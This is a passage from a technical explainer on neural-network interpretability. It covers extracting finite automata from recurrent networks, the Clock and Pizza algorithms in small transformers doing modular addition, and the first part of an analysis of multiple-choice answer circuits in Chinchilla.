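A simple example is a network whose hidden state is a single number that starts at 0.9. The network multiplies this number by 2 when it reads a 0 and by −2 when it reads a 1, applies tanh, and accepts if the result is positive. With q = 2, the two regions are the negative and the positive numbers. From 0.9, reading 0 gives 0.947 and reading 1 gives −0.947. From −0.947, reading 0 gives −0.956 and reading 1 gives 0.956. So a 0 keeps the network in the same region and a 1 moves it to the other, which is the two-state automaton described above. With q = 40, 0.947 and 0.956 fall into different intervals, so the procedure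 produces four states, which minimisation merges into two.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, also used equal intervals. They explored the regions breadth-first, trying shorter strings before longer ones, and represented each region by a single hidden state. The resulting automaton is a simplified model in the strict sense, because it gives the answers the network would give if, after every symbol, someone replaced the hidden state with the representative of its region.

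Dividing each entry of the hidden state into *q* equal intervals soon becomes impractical, because 50 entries give 2⁵⁰ regions (about 10¹⁵) even with *q* = 2. Clustering with *k*-means avoids this by fixing the number of regions. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) describe a typical version, which they used for comparison, in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. They collected the hidden state after every prefix of every sample string and grouped these vectors into 20 clusters. Each cluster became a state of the machine, and majority votes among its vectors determined whether that state was accepting and which state each symbol led to.

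The researcher still has to choose *q* or the number of clusters. Giles and colleagues suggested extracting automata with several settings and taking the smallest one that appears repeatedly. They tested this on a randomly generated language whose smallest automaton has ten states, and they guessed that automaton correctly without looking at it first. Other values of *q* mostly gave automata with more than 100 states.

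The trained networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%, while the extracted automaton made no mistakes. That is an improvement for someone who wants the grammar, but the automaton disagrees with the network on every string the network gets wrong, so it is not perfectly faithful to the network. Preferring small automata makes such disagreements more likely, because a network's mistakes rarely follow a simple rule.

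### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that automata extracted in this way can be illusory. The first argument is that automata theory and clustering identify states differently. In automata theory, two situations are the same state if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, while clustering groups hidden states by the distance between them at one moment.

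Marzouk (2020) formalizes this definition in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. Two strings are equivalent if, for every suffix added to both, the resulting strings are either both in the language or both outside it. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many of these equivalence classes. Each class is then one state of the smallest automaton.

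If two strings leave a recurrent network in the same hidden state, the network will respond identically to any input that follows, so the strings can share a state in the finite-state machine. The extraction method in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) therefore assigns two strings to the same state when their hidden states are the same. If the hidden states are only close, the network may respond differently to later input.

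One of Kolen's examples is a system whose hidden state is a number *x* between 0 and 1. Each step doubles *x* and drops the whole-number part, and the output is A, B or C depending on which third of the range *x* lies in. Two runs that start at 0.100 and 0.101 produce the same first eight outputs, AABCBABC. The next output is B in the first run and C in the second, because the difference between their values of *x* has doubled eight times, to 0.256.

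Smaller regions don't solve the problem. If we divide the range into equal intervals of any width, each step doubles an interval's width, so hidden states that shared one interval spread across at least two. The extracted machine then has at least two possible transitions for the same state and input, which makes it look random even though the system is deterministic.

Recurrent networks can behave the same way. Kolen ran a network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole set of hidden states the network visits.

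Kolen's second argument is that the choice of regions can change what kind of language the researcher finds. In one example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. One turn of the wheel gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The sequences from wheels turning at many different speeds form a language in which the number of l's must match the number of r's to within one. No finite automaton can check this, but a machine with a stack can, which makes the language context-free.

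If the observer divides the circle into three regions and writes "r", "c" or "l", the three runs must have matching lengths, and a single stack can't check all of them. The language is now context-sensitive, one class higher than before, even though the wheels are the same.

The wheel example weakens the case for automaton extraction less than it seems to. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three sequences per turn with two regions, and at most seven with three, and any finite set of sequences is a regular language. Unlimited counting is needed only when Kolen pools the sequences from many wheels, whereas researchers usually extract an automaton from a single network.

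The first argument is harder to dismiss, though Kolen's three-unit network receives no input symbols and says little about how often trained networks behave like this. Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that trained networks do get worse on long strings because their internal representation of the states becomes unstable. They also built networks by hand, with one unit for each state, and worked out when a unit keeps its value. In a simplified form of their analysis, each step changes a unit's value *x* to

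1 / (1 + e^{H(1 − 2x)/2})

where H is the strength of the weights. With H = 3, a value of 0.9 falls to 0.77, 0.69 and 0.64 and drifts towards 0.5, so the information fades. With H = 6 it rises to 0.92 and settles near 0.93. Omlin and Giles built such a network for an automaton with 100 states, and once H was above 6.3 it made no errors on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each.

In a network like this, small differences shrink and clustering is safe. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, cite a 1996 proof by Mike Casey that any recurrent network which robustly recognises a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond to the automaton. Kolen's warning therefore matters most for networks that have not robustly learned their language. High accuracy on familiar strings is not enough to show that a network has done so.

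### Refining the partition with counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that with both equal intervals and *k*-means, the researcher fixes the partition before the extraction starts and cannot tell if it is too coarse. Their alternative builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

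L* learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether the language contains a particular string. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, supplies a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. L* keeps a list of strings that lead to different states and a list of endings to try on them. It treats two strings as leading to the same state until adding one of the endings to both produces one string in the language and one outside it. This is the Myhill–Nerode definition restricted to the endings tried so far, and each counterexample supplies a new ending.

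Weiss and colleagues use the trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy because the network can classify any string. To answer an equivalence query, they partition the network's hidden states, extract an automaton from the partition, and search for disagreements between it and the automaton L* proposed.

Suppose the partition puts the hidden states after "(" and "((" in one region, while L*'s automaton assigns the two strings to different states. There must then be some ending that L*'s automaton accepts after one string and rejects after the other. Here that ending is ")", because the automaton accepts "()" and rejects "(()". The automaton from the partition has to treat both strings alike, so at least one of the automata doesn't match the network. Weiss and colleagues check by running "()" and "(()" through the network. If the network disagrees with L*'s automaton on either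 string, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region contains hidden states that lead to different outputs after the same ending, and the algorithm splits it.

The search begins with a single region. The first split can create up to about a thousand regions, so that the search doesn't end too early with a tiny automaton, and each later split adds only one. The method answers Kolen's first argument because the distance between hidden states gives only a tentative grouping, which can be revised when the network's behaviour on actual strings contradicts it. The researcher still influences the type of machine, though, because L* always proposes a finite automaton, even if the language isn't regular.

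Weiss and colleagues, for example, trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognize balanced round brackets in strings that also contained letters. The balanced training strings were nested up to depth 11, and training continued until both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. L* then ran for up to 400 seconds on each network. Each automaton it proposed handled brackets correctly up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. With the refined partition, the automata reached depth 8 for both networks and agreed with them on 99.98% of the training strings.

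For comparison, they replaced the search with random sampling, testing up to 1,000 random strings of each length. The automaton for the GRU reached only depth 2 and 87.12% agreement, and the one for the LSTM reached depth 3 and 94.19%. Useful counterexamples are very rare among random strings. If an automaton handles depth 2 correctly and rejects everything deeper, only about one in three million random ten-character strings would expose the error, compared with about one in 4,400 random thirty-character strings.

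They also tried *k*-means on the hidden states from the training strings, with up to 100 clusters. The best automata only roughly matched the language of balanced brackets nested to depth 3, because they also accepted some unbalanced strings. On networks trained on random regular languages, the older method of equal intervals often produced more than 60,000 states and was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. The incomplete automata were usually over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but they covered almost none of the strings with 1,000 symbols.

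The 99.98% figure applies to familiar strings. An automaton that tracks brackets only to depth 8 must fail on some deeper strings, and it disagrees with the network wherever the network still classifies those strings correctly. This faithfulness gap is unavoidable whenever a network has learned more than a finite automaton of that size can express. The GRU had not learned balanced brackets perfectly either. Despite its perfect score in training, it accepted an unbalanced string that was one of the last counterexamples.

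The search found more serious faults in an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues had trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. By the calculation in the previous section, 2,000 tests without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.15%, but only for strings from the same source as the test strings.

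This attempt to simplify the network failed. L* ran out of time after building a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the *k*-means automaton rejected every string. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The L* search was still a very effective test of the network.

### Whether an algorithm can prove equivalence

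Every counterexample from this method is genuine, because the method checks it against the network's own classification. Agreement between the two automata is weaker evidence, since both can differ from the network. In 54 further experiments on random regular languages, Weiss and colleagues recovered the exact training language 36 times. In one of the other 18, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

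In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent network is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. The result applies to networks that give each string a weight, as a language model does, and that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

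The proof uses an older result that a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera use one entry of such a network's hidden state, which stays at 0 while the program runs and becomes 1 if it halts. They set the output weights so that, while this entry is 0, the network gives probability ½ to another letter *a* and ½ to the end of the string. A string of *n* a's then has weight 1/2^{n+1}, the same as in an automaton with a single state. If the program halts, some strings get different weights, so the network is equivalent to the automaton only if the program never halts. No algorithm can decide that for all programs.

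A network that accepts strings whose weight is above a certain threshold is closer to the ones that Weiss and colleagues studied. Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open question whether an algorithm can decide if such a network is equivalent to an ordinary finite automaton. Chen and colleagues, whom they cite, had already shown that no algorithm can always decide whether a general ReLU network of this kind accepts any string. That seems to settle the question for general ReLU networks, because a network that accepts nothing is equivalent to the automaton that rejects everything.

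In practice, a recurrent network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many possible hidden states and is already a finite automaton. A computer could in principle enumerate these states, but a hidden state of 50 32-bit numbers has 2^1600 possible values.

Equivalence becomes decidable when string length is limited, but checking it exactly can still take exponential time for the ReLU networks in the proof. For networks whose weights form a proper probability distribution, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs by more than *c* between the network and the automaton. It lists strings until they account for at least 1 − *c* of the total probability in each model. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most *c* in both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than *c*.

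This procedure may need an enormous number of strings. Even with a limit on string length, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always solves it in polynomial time. It remains NP-hard for networks that need only two bits per number. All of these results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check.

### How often clusters match the states

Kolen's argument shows that clusters can mislead, but not how often they do. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this on 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages. They knew the smallest automaton for each language, so they could label every hidden state with the state that this automaton would be in after the same string. They then clustered the hidden states without using the labels and measured how mixed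 each cluster was:

ambiguity = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of the cluster's members with label *s*, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states. An ambiguity of 0 means all members have the same label, and 1 means all labels are equally common. For an automaton with four states, a cluster in which 90% of the members have one label and 10% another has an ambiguity of 0.23.

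With eight clusters for every state of the automaton, *k*-means separated the states perfectly in 58% of the networks. Ambiguity averaged only 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. Networks apparently use several clusters for a single state. The networks that Muškardin and colleagues built by hand formed a separate cluster for each transition, so the hidden state for a given automaton state depended on how the network had reached it.

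Another clustering method, mean shift, was perfect for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states. A cluster with only one or two members is bound to have low ambiguity but hardly simplifies the network.

Muškardin and colleagues conclude that the clusters mostly correspond to states, but they advise against relying on this alone in safety-critical applications. The conditions were also favourable, since the languages were regular and the randomly generated ones had at most 12 states. An automaton for brackets up to depth 8 needs ten states. Eight clusters per state would make 80, yet *k*-means failed on Weiss and colleagues' bracket networks with as many as 100. The labels, moreover, come from the correct automaton and not from the network, some of whose answers were wrong. (Untrained networks can have clusters too, a problem that returns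 in the case of a transformer trained on sequences with known hidden states.)

Merrill and Tsilivis's state-merging method doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. They start with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of the sample strings, each labelled with the network's answer for that prefix. This tree reproduces the sample but can't handle new strings. They then merge two states if they have the same label and their hidden states have a cosine similarity above 0.99. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton process strings of any length.

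They tested it on the Tomita languages, a long-standing benchmark of seven small regular languages. With 300 sample strings, state merging recovered the correct automaton for the first six every time. For the seventh, it agreed with the network on 99.62% of new strings on average and found the exact automaton in three of five runs. The *k*-means version did as well on the first six but reached only 57.35% on the seventh. Weiss and colleagues had recovered all seven with L*.

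State merging still assumes that hidden states close to each other represent the same automaton state, so the result depends on the threshold for merging. When Merrill and Tsilivis lowered it to 0.5 for a language that repeats "ab", the method merged too many states and the automaton accepted only the empty string. They also found that extraction became easier when they continued training after the network had reached 100% accuracy. On the sixth language, extraction needed far fewer sample strings after 20 passes through the training data than after two, although the network had perfect accuracy at both points. The extra training had apparently moved hidden states that represented the same automaton state closer together.

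Recent work has moved beyond small artificial alphabets. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata that can read very large or infinite alphabets, such as vectors of decimal numbers. Ginn and colleagues extract transducers, automata that write output as they read. Their tasks include turning a word and its grammatical tags into an inflected form, working out a word's pronunciation, and modernising old spellings.

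Ginn and colleagues want accurate transducers more than an explanation of a network, so they train the network to encourage stable, well-separated hidden states. They cluster these with *k*-means and then split clusters with conflicting transitions, much as Weiss and colleagues do. On inflection in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the result was as accurate as a transducer written by human experts (86.5%), but it had 280 states instead of 30. Accuracy was much lower on pronunciation, with only 20% for French, partly because the network reads from left to right and a letter's pronunciation often depends on the next letter, as with the *c* in "cat" and "cent". These scores compare the transducer with the correct answers, and Ginn and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with the network.

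A transducer can only follow transitions that its builders have recorded, whereas a network produces some output for any input. Ginn and colleagues therefore collected hidden states from both the training data and artificial strings, such as words combined with grammatical tags they had not appeared with. Leaving out the artificial strings lowered accuracy on their inflection and pronunciation data by up to 8 percentage points.

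## A small transformer that adds numbers around a clock

Modular addition has a finite number of possible inputs, whereas an automaton and a recurrent network can't be compared on every string because there are infinitely many. The network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output (a + b) mod p, the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Adding hours on a clock works this way with p = 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses p = 113, which gives 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to test them all.

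They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units on 30% of the pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

### Why the numbers lie on circles

The network first looks up a 128-entry vector for each number, called its embedding. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding of a number *t* consists almost entirely of the waves cos(w_k t) and sin(w_k t), where w_k = 2πk/113 and the whole number *k* is the frequency. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies had a noticeable size in the embeddings, and the rest of the network relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

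For any one frequency, plotting the cosine against the sine puts the 113 numbers at equal distances around a circle. PCA finds these circles because, over all values of *t*, the squares of each wave sum to p/2 and the products of any two different waves sum to zero. So if the network represents the waves along perpendicular directions, those directions are the principal components. If it also gives the sine and cosine of one frequency equal strength, they have equal variance and rank next to each other. Components 1 and 2 then show one circle, components 3 and 4 the next, and so on.

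Waves in a PCA plot are weak evidence by themselves, since they can be an artefact of PCA. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform instead, which measures how much of each wave a set of numbers contains. Its directions are fixed in advance, so they don't depend on the data.

### Adding by rotation

On a circle, adding *b* to *a* means turning by the angle of *b*. The network has only sines and cosines to work with, but two school identities are enough:

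cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For example, 80 + 50 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. At frequency 1, each step is 360°/113, or about 3.19°, so 80 lies at 254.87° and 50 at 159.29°. Their (cosine, sine) pairs are (−0.261, −0.965) and (−0.935, 0.354). The angle-addition identities combine these into (0.59, 0.81), which is the point for 17, at 54.16°.

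The network must then score every possible answer *c*. It uses

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other. The final weight matrices can compute this because it only multiplies the two values already found by constants and adds the results.

A single circle hardly separates 17 from 18, which score 1 and 0.998. Frequency 14 separates them well, but 25 then scores 0.998 because eight steps at that frequency make almost a whole number of turns (8 × 14 = 112). At frequency 35, however, 25 scores −0.990. If we add the scores from all five key frequencies with equal weight, 17 gets 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

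The products in the identities come partly from attention. In two heads, the attention weight on *a* is roughly 0.5 plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. Each head multiplies this weight by value vectors that also contain waves, which produces terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The other two heads mainly strengthen the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, Nanda and colleagues could explain over 85% of the unit's variance with such products at a single frequency.

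### Keeping or removing the key frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by writing the network's output scores for all input pairs as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*, setting some of the waves to zero and measuring the loss. The original network's loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered it to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

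They did the same inside the network by projecting the MLP's activations onto the ten directions that the output matrix uses for the five sines and five cosines, which halved the loss. Removing only those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. Their losses also fell when only the key frequencies remained, and rose to between 6.5 and 11 without them.

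The simplified model's lower loss means it is not an exact copy, since it gives the right answers slightly more probability than the original does. But both losses are small enough to rule out any mistakes on the unseen pairs. A model that gets a pair wrong gives the right answer a probability of at most ½, so its loss on that pair is at least 0.69. One mistake would make the average loss over the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs at least 0.00008, over 300 times the original's. Both models therefore get every unseen pair right, and so they agree on all of them. Because this result covers the whole set, it has no sampling error and needs no worst-case factor for a shift in the inputs.

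Nanda and colleagues used the same operations to follow the network through training. They tracked the restricted loss, with only the key frequencies kept, and the excluded loss on the training pairs, with the key frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorizing answers without using the circles. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses on training and unseen pairs stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was starting to rely on the circles for answers it already got right. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorized solution.

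For thousands of passes, then, a perfect score on familiar pairs could come from either of two very different computations, and removing a few frequencies could distinguish them. But the method is limited as a warning signal because, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

### The clock and the pizza

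The circles suggest that the network adds by rotation, but they are also compatible with another method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar networks trained with p = 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other had its attention fixed so that every position always received the same weight, which prevents attention from multiplying anything. Both learned the task perfectly, and both had embeddings that formed nearly perfect circles in their leading principal components.

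The standard network matched the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with fixed attention used one they call the Pizza, because it works inside the circle and not on its edge. It averages the two embeddings:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies on a line through the centre at half the answer's angle. The sign of the first factor determines which side of the centre it falls on, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. For 80 + 50 at frequency 1 with p = 113, the answer is 17, which has an angle of 54.16°. The average is (−0.598, −0.306), at an angle of 207.08°, which is opposite half the answer's angle, 27.08°. Doubling either 27.08° or 207.08° gives 54.16° (modulo 360°).

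The network doubles the angle with absolute values, which the ReLU units in its MLP can easily build. It relies on the approximation |cos x| − |sin x| ≈ cos 2x. The resulting scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 80 + 50, the extra factor cuts the right answer's score from 1 to 0.67. If *a* and *b* lie opposite each other, the factor is zero and the circle provides no information. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 2 and 8 average to the centre and so do 3 and 9, although the first pair sums to 10 and the second to 0. Using several circles solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

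These formulas lead to two measurements. Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to E_a and E_b affect a given output score. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over many examples. The gradients should be the same in the Pizza, because it uses only the sum of the embeddings. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is calculated from the correct answers' scores. It is their average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b, divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. It is low when a − b largely determines the score, as in the Pizza.

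Zhong and colleagues also built simplified models by keeping only some principal components of the embeddings.

| | Standard attention (Clock) | Fixed attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.4% | 99.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with the first six components | 100% | 91.4% |

With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, that 75% could have looked like decent support for the wrong algorithm.

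So an accurate plot of the embeddings can show circles that the network depends on without showing how later layers combine them. Testing every input doesn't reveal this either, because two networks that answer all 3,481 pairs correctly give the same answers even if they use different algorithms. Such networks differ in the sizes of their scores, in their gradients and in how damage affects them. These differences matter little for predicting the answers, but predicting the effect of deleting a circle requires knowing which algorithm the network uses.

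Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention continuously between fixed and standard. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply as the attention moved toward standard, and wider networks switched later. They found a Pizza even with standard attention, in a very wide network. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings by the study's strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That seems too strong given these figures, though some of the excluded networks may have had slightly distorted circles.

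### Whether these are two algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders when divided by smaller numbers. For example, if a number below 12 leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4, it must be 7. The theorem can't be used exactly here because 113 is prime, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of candidates. In the example above, frequency 14 favours 17 and its near neighbours on that circle, such as 9 and 25, and frequency 35 then rules out those two neighbours.

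McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to outscore the others by a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their bound implies at least a 90% chance that six randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a score of 6 and every other answer less than 5.4. In the networks they trained on many different values of p, the number of frequencies closely followed the logarithmic trend.

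Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the Clock occurs in practice. They model the input to each MLP unit as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ are fixed offsets. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the inputs to all units of one frequency lie on a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that needs four dimensions. The Clock's circle appears in neither case. They applied PCA to the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two components explained over 99% of the variance and the plot showed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each type and found that the phases had almost the same distribution in both types.

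This is good evidence that the two types send similar vectors into their MLPs, but weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm, because networks that share a disc could still differ in later steps, as networks that shared a circle did. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured a difference between the two types. On a scale of distance between distributions where 0 means identical, the types were 0.03 apart in their phases but 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity. For comparison, the two most extreme designs, which add the embeddings or join them end to end, were 1.35 apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues stress that neither of the older measurements always separates the two types. They also report that a few units in networks with standard attention do receive a wave in a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak multiplier.

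The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm includes. All these studies describe circular embeddings, units tuned to single frequencies and a sum over frequencies that singles out the answer, so at that level of detail there is one algorithm. But nobody has yet explained away the differences in gradients and in the response to deleted circles at the level of individual operations.

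Work from 2026 has filled in how the units cooperate. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks without attention and found that each unit's output phase is twice its input phase, with the phases spread evenly across units. A short calculation shows why this works for units that square their input, the case they use for their theory. Squaring cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), multiplying by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) and averaging over all φ leaves

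cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

The unwanted terms cancel, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote among noisy units. The result has a Pizza-like factor that depends on a − b. Summed over all frequencies, it peaks at the right answer, with false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. He and colleagues also prove that frequencies compete within each unit during training, and that which one dominates depends on the random starting weights. That would explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks settled on different frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU units also add correctly when their phases for *a* and *b* are random and independent instead of equal, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

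### Multiplication and months

A simplification can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong directions. Networks that learn to multiply modulo 113 seemed to use nearly every frequency, so their algorithm looked much more complicated. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the use of the Fourier transform suited to addition. If we write each number as a power of a suitable base, we can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the waves are functions of the exponent instead of the number itself, a few frequencies are again enough to describe the embeddings. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the account of single-frequency units to a broader class of mathematical operations.

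In one large language model, the circular embedding of months does not show how the model adds them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and later converts 14 into February, rather than rotating August six steps around the circle.

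Feucht and colleagues showed this with activation patching. They used DAS to find the relevant directions in the main hidden state, where DAS is less prone to dormant pathways than in an MLP. When they patched these directions from the months question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Across all examples, the patched model gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, and never gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both mean March and would share a point on a circle of months.

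The distinction also explains some of the model's mistakes. The model often answers incorrectly when asked which month comes twenty months after October. Patching showed that in 63% of such failures on month questions, it had computed the right sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) but converted it to the wrong month.

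## Multiple-choice answering in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model

Researchers can test a modular addition network on every possible input, but a large language model has too many inputs for that. They have to fit the simplified model to one kind of prompt and then test how far it holds for others. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, did this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022. The study is still useful because the same simplification matched the model on ordinary questions and then partly failed when the researchers changed the answer labels.

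### How the model finds the right letter

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with four options each. Every prompt began with a sentence about an intelligent AI that answers multiple-choice questions on some subject. The question and the options (A) to (D) followed, and the prompt ended with "Answer: (". To continue it correctly, the model had to identify the right option and then produce its letter.

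Producing the letter of the right option can be difficult for a language model. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, close to guessing, but reached 32% when scored on the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the larger model gets from the right option to its letter, using six subjects on which it does well.

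Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP directly raises the score of the right letter relative to the other three. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Some of these heads always favour the same letter, and others spread their attention over all four. The most interesting ones, which they call "correct letter" heads, attend from the last position in the prompt to the label of the right option and raise the score of that letter.

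In Chinchilla, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The label (B) comes before the text of option B, so the hidden state at that label can reflect whether option A was right but not whether B is. The correct letter heads therefore depend heavily on their queries at the last position, which comes after all the options. Other heads, called "content gatherers", attend to the text of the right option and bring information about it to the last position, where it shapes those queries.

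### Three directions for four labels

For each correct letter head, Lieberum and colleagues split the query and the keys into an average over many prompts and a part specific to the prompt:

q = q_μ + q_δ and k = k_μ + k_δ

The attention score is then the sum of four terms:

q·k = q_μ·k_μ + q_δ·k_μ + q_μ·k_δ + q_δ·k_δ

The average key k_μ is the same for all four labels, so the two terms that contain it can't favour one label over another. The term q_μ·k_δ could favour the right label if the keys themselves marked it, but in practice only q_δ·k_δ, the product of the two prompt-specific parts, varied with the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the average query helps the head attend to labels in general and ignore other words.

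The researchers collected the keys at the four labels and the query at the last position from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and ran one SVD on the combined keys and queries for each head. Three components explained roughly 65–80% of the variance. For the values, which they did not centre, three components explained 80–90%. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed towards the key cluster of the right answer but were more scattered, perhaps because the model's predictions were sometimes uncertain.

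Finding three directions is weak evidence about what the head represents, because four centred points span at most three. Any head that gives each of four labels its own key would produce a similar result, whether it uses the letters themselves, their order in the list or something else.

As a small example of how such a head works, suppose the prompt-specific keys for A, B, C and D are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), the corners of a tetrahedron. If B is the correct answer and the query is also (1, −1, −1), the scores are −1, 3, −1 and −1. Softmax over these four scores gives B 95% of the attention.

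### The match on ordinary questions

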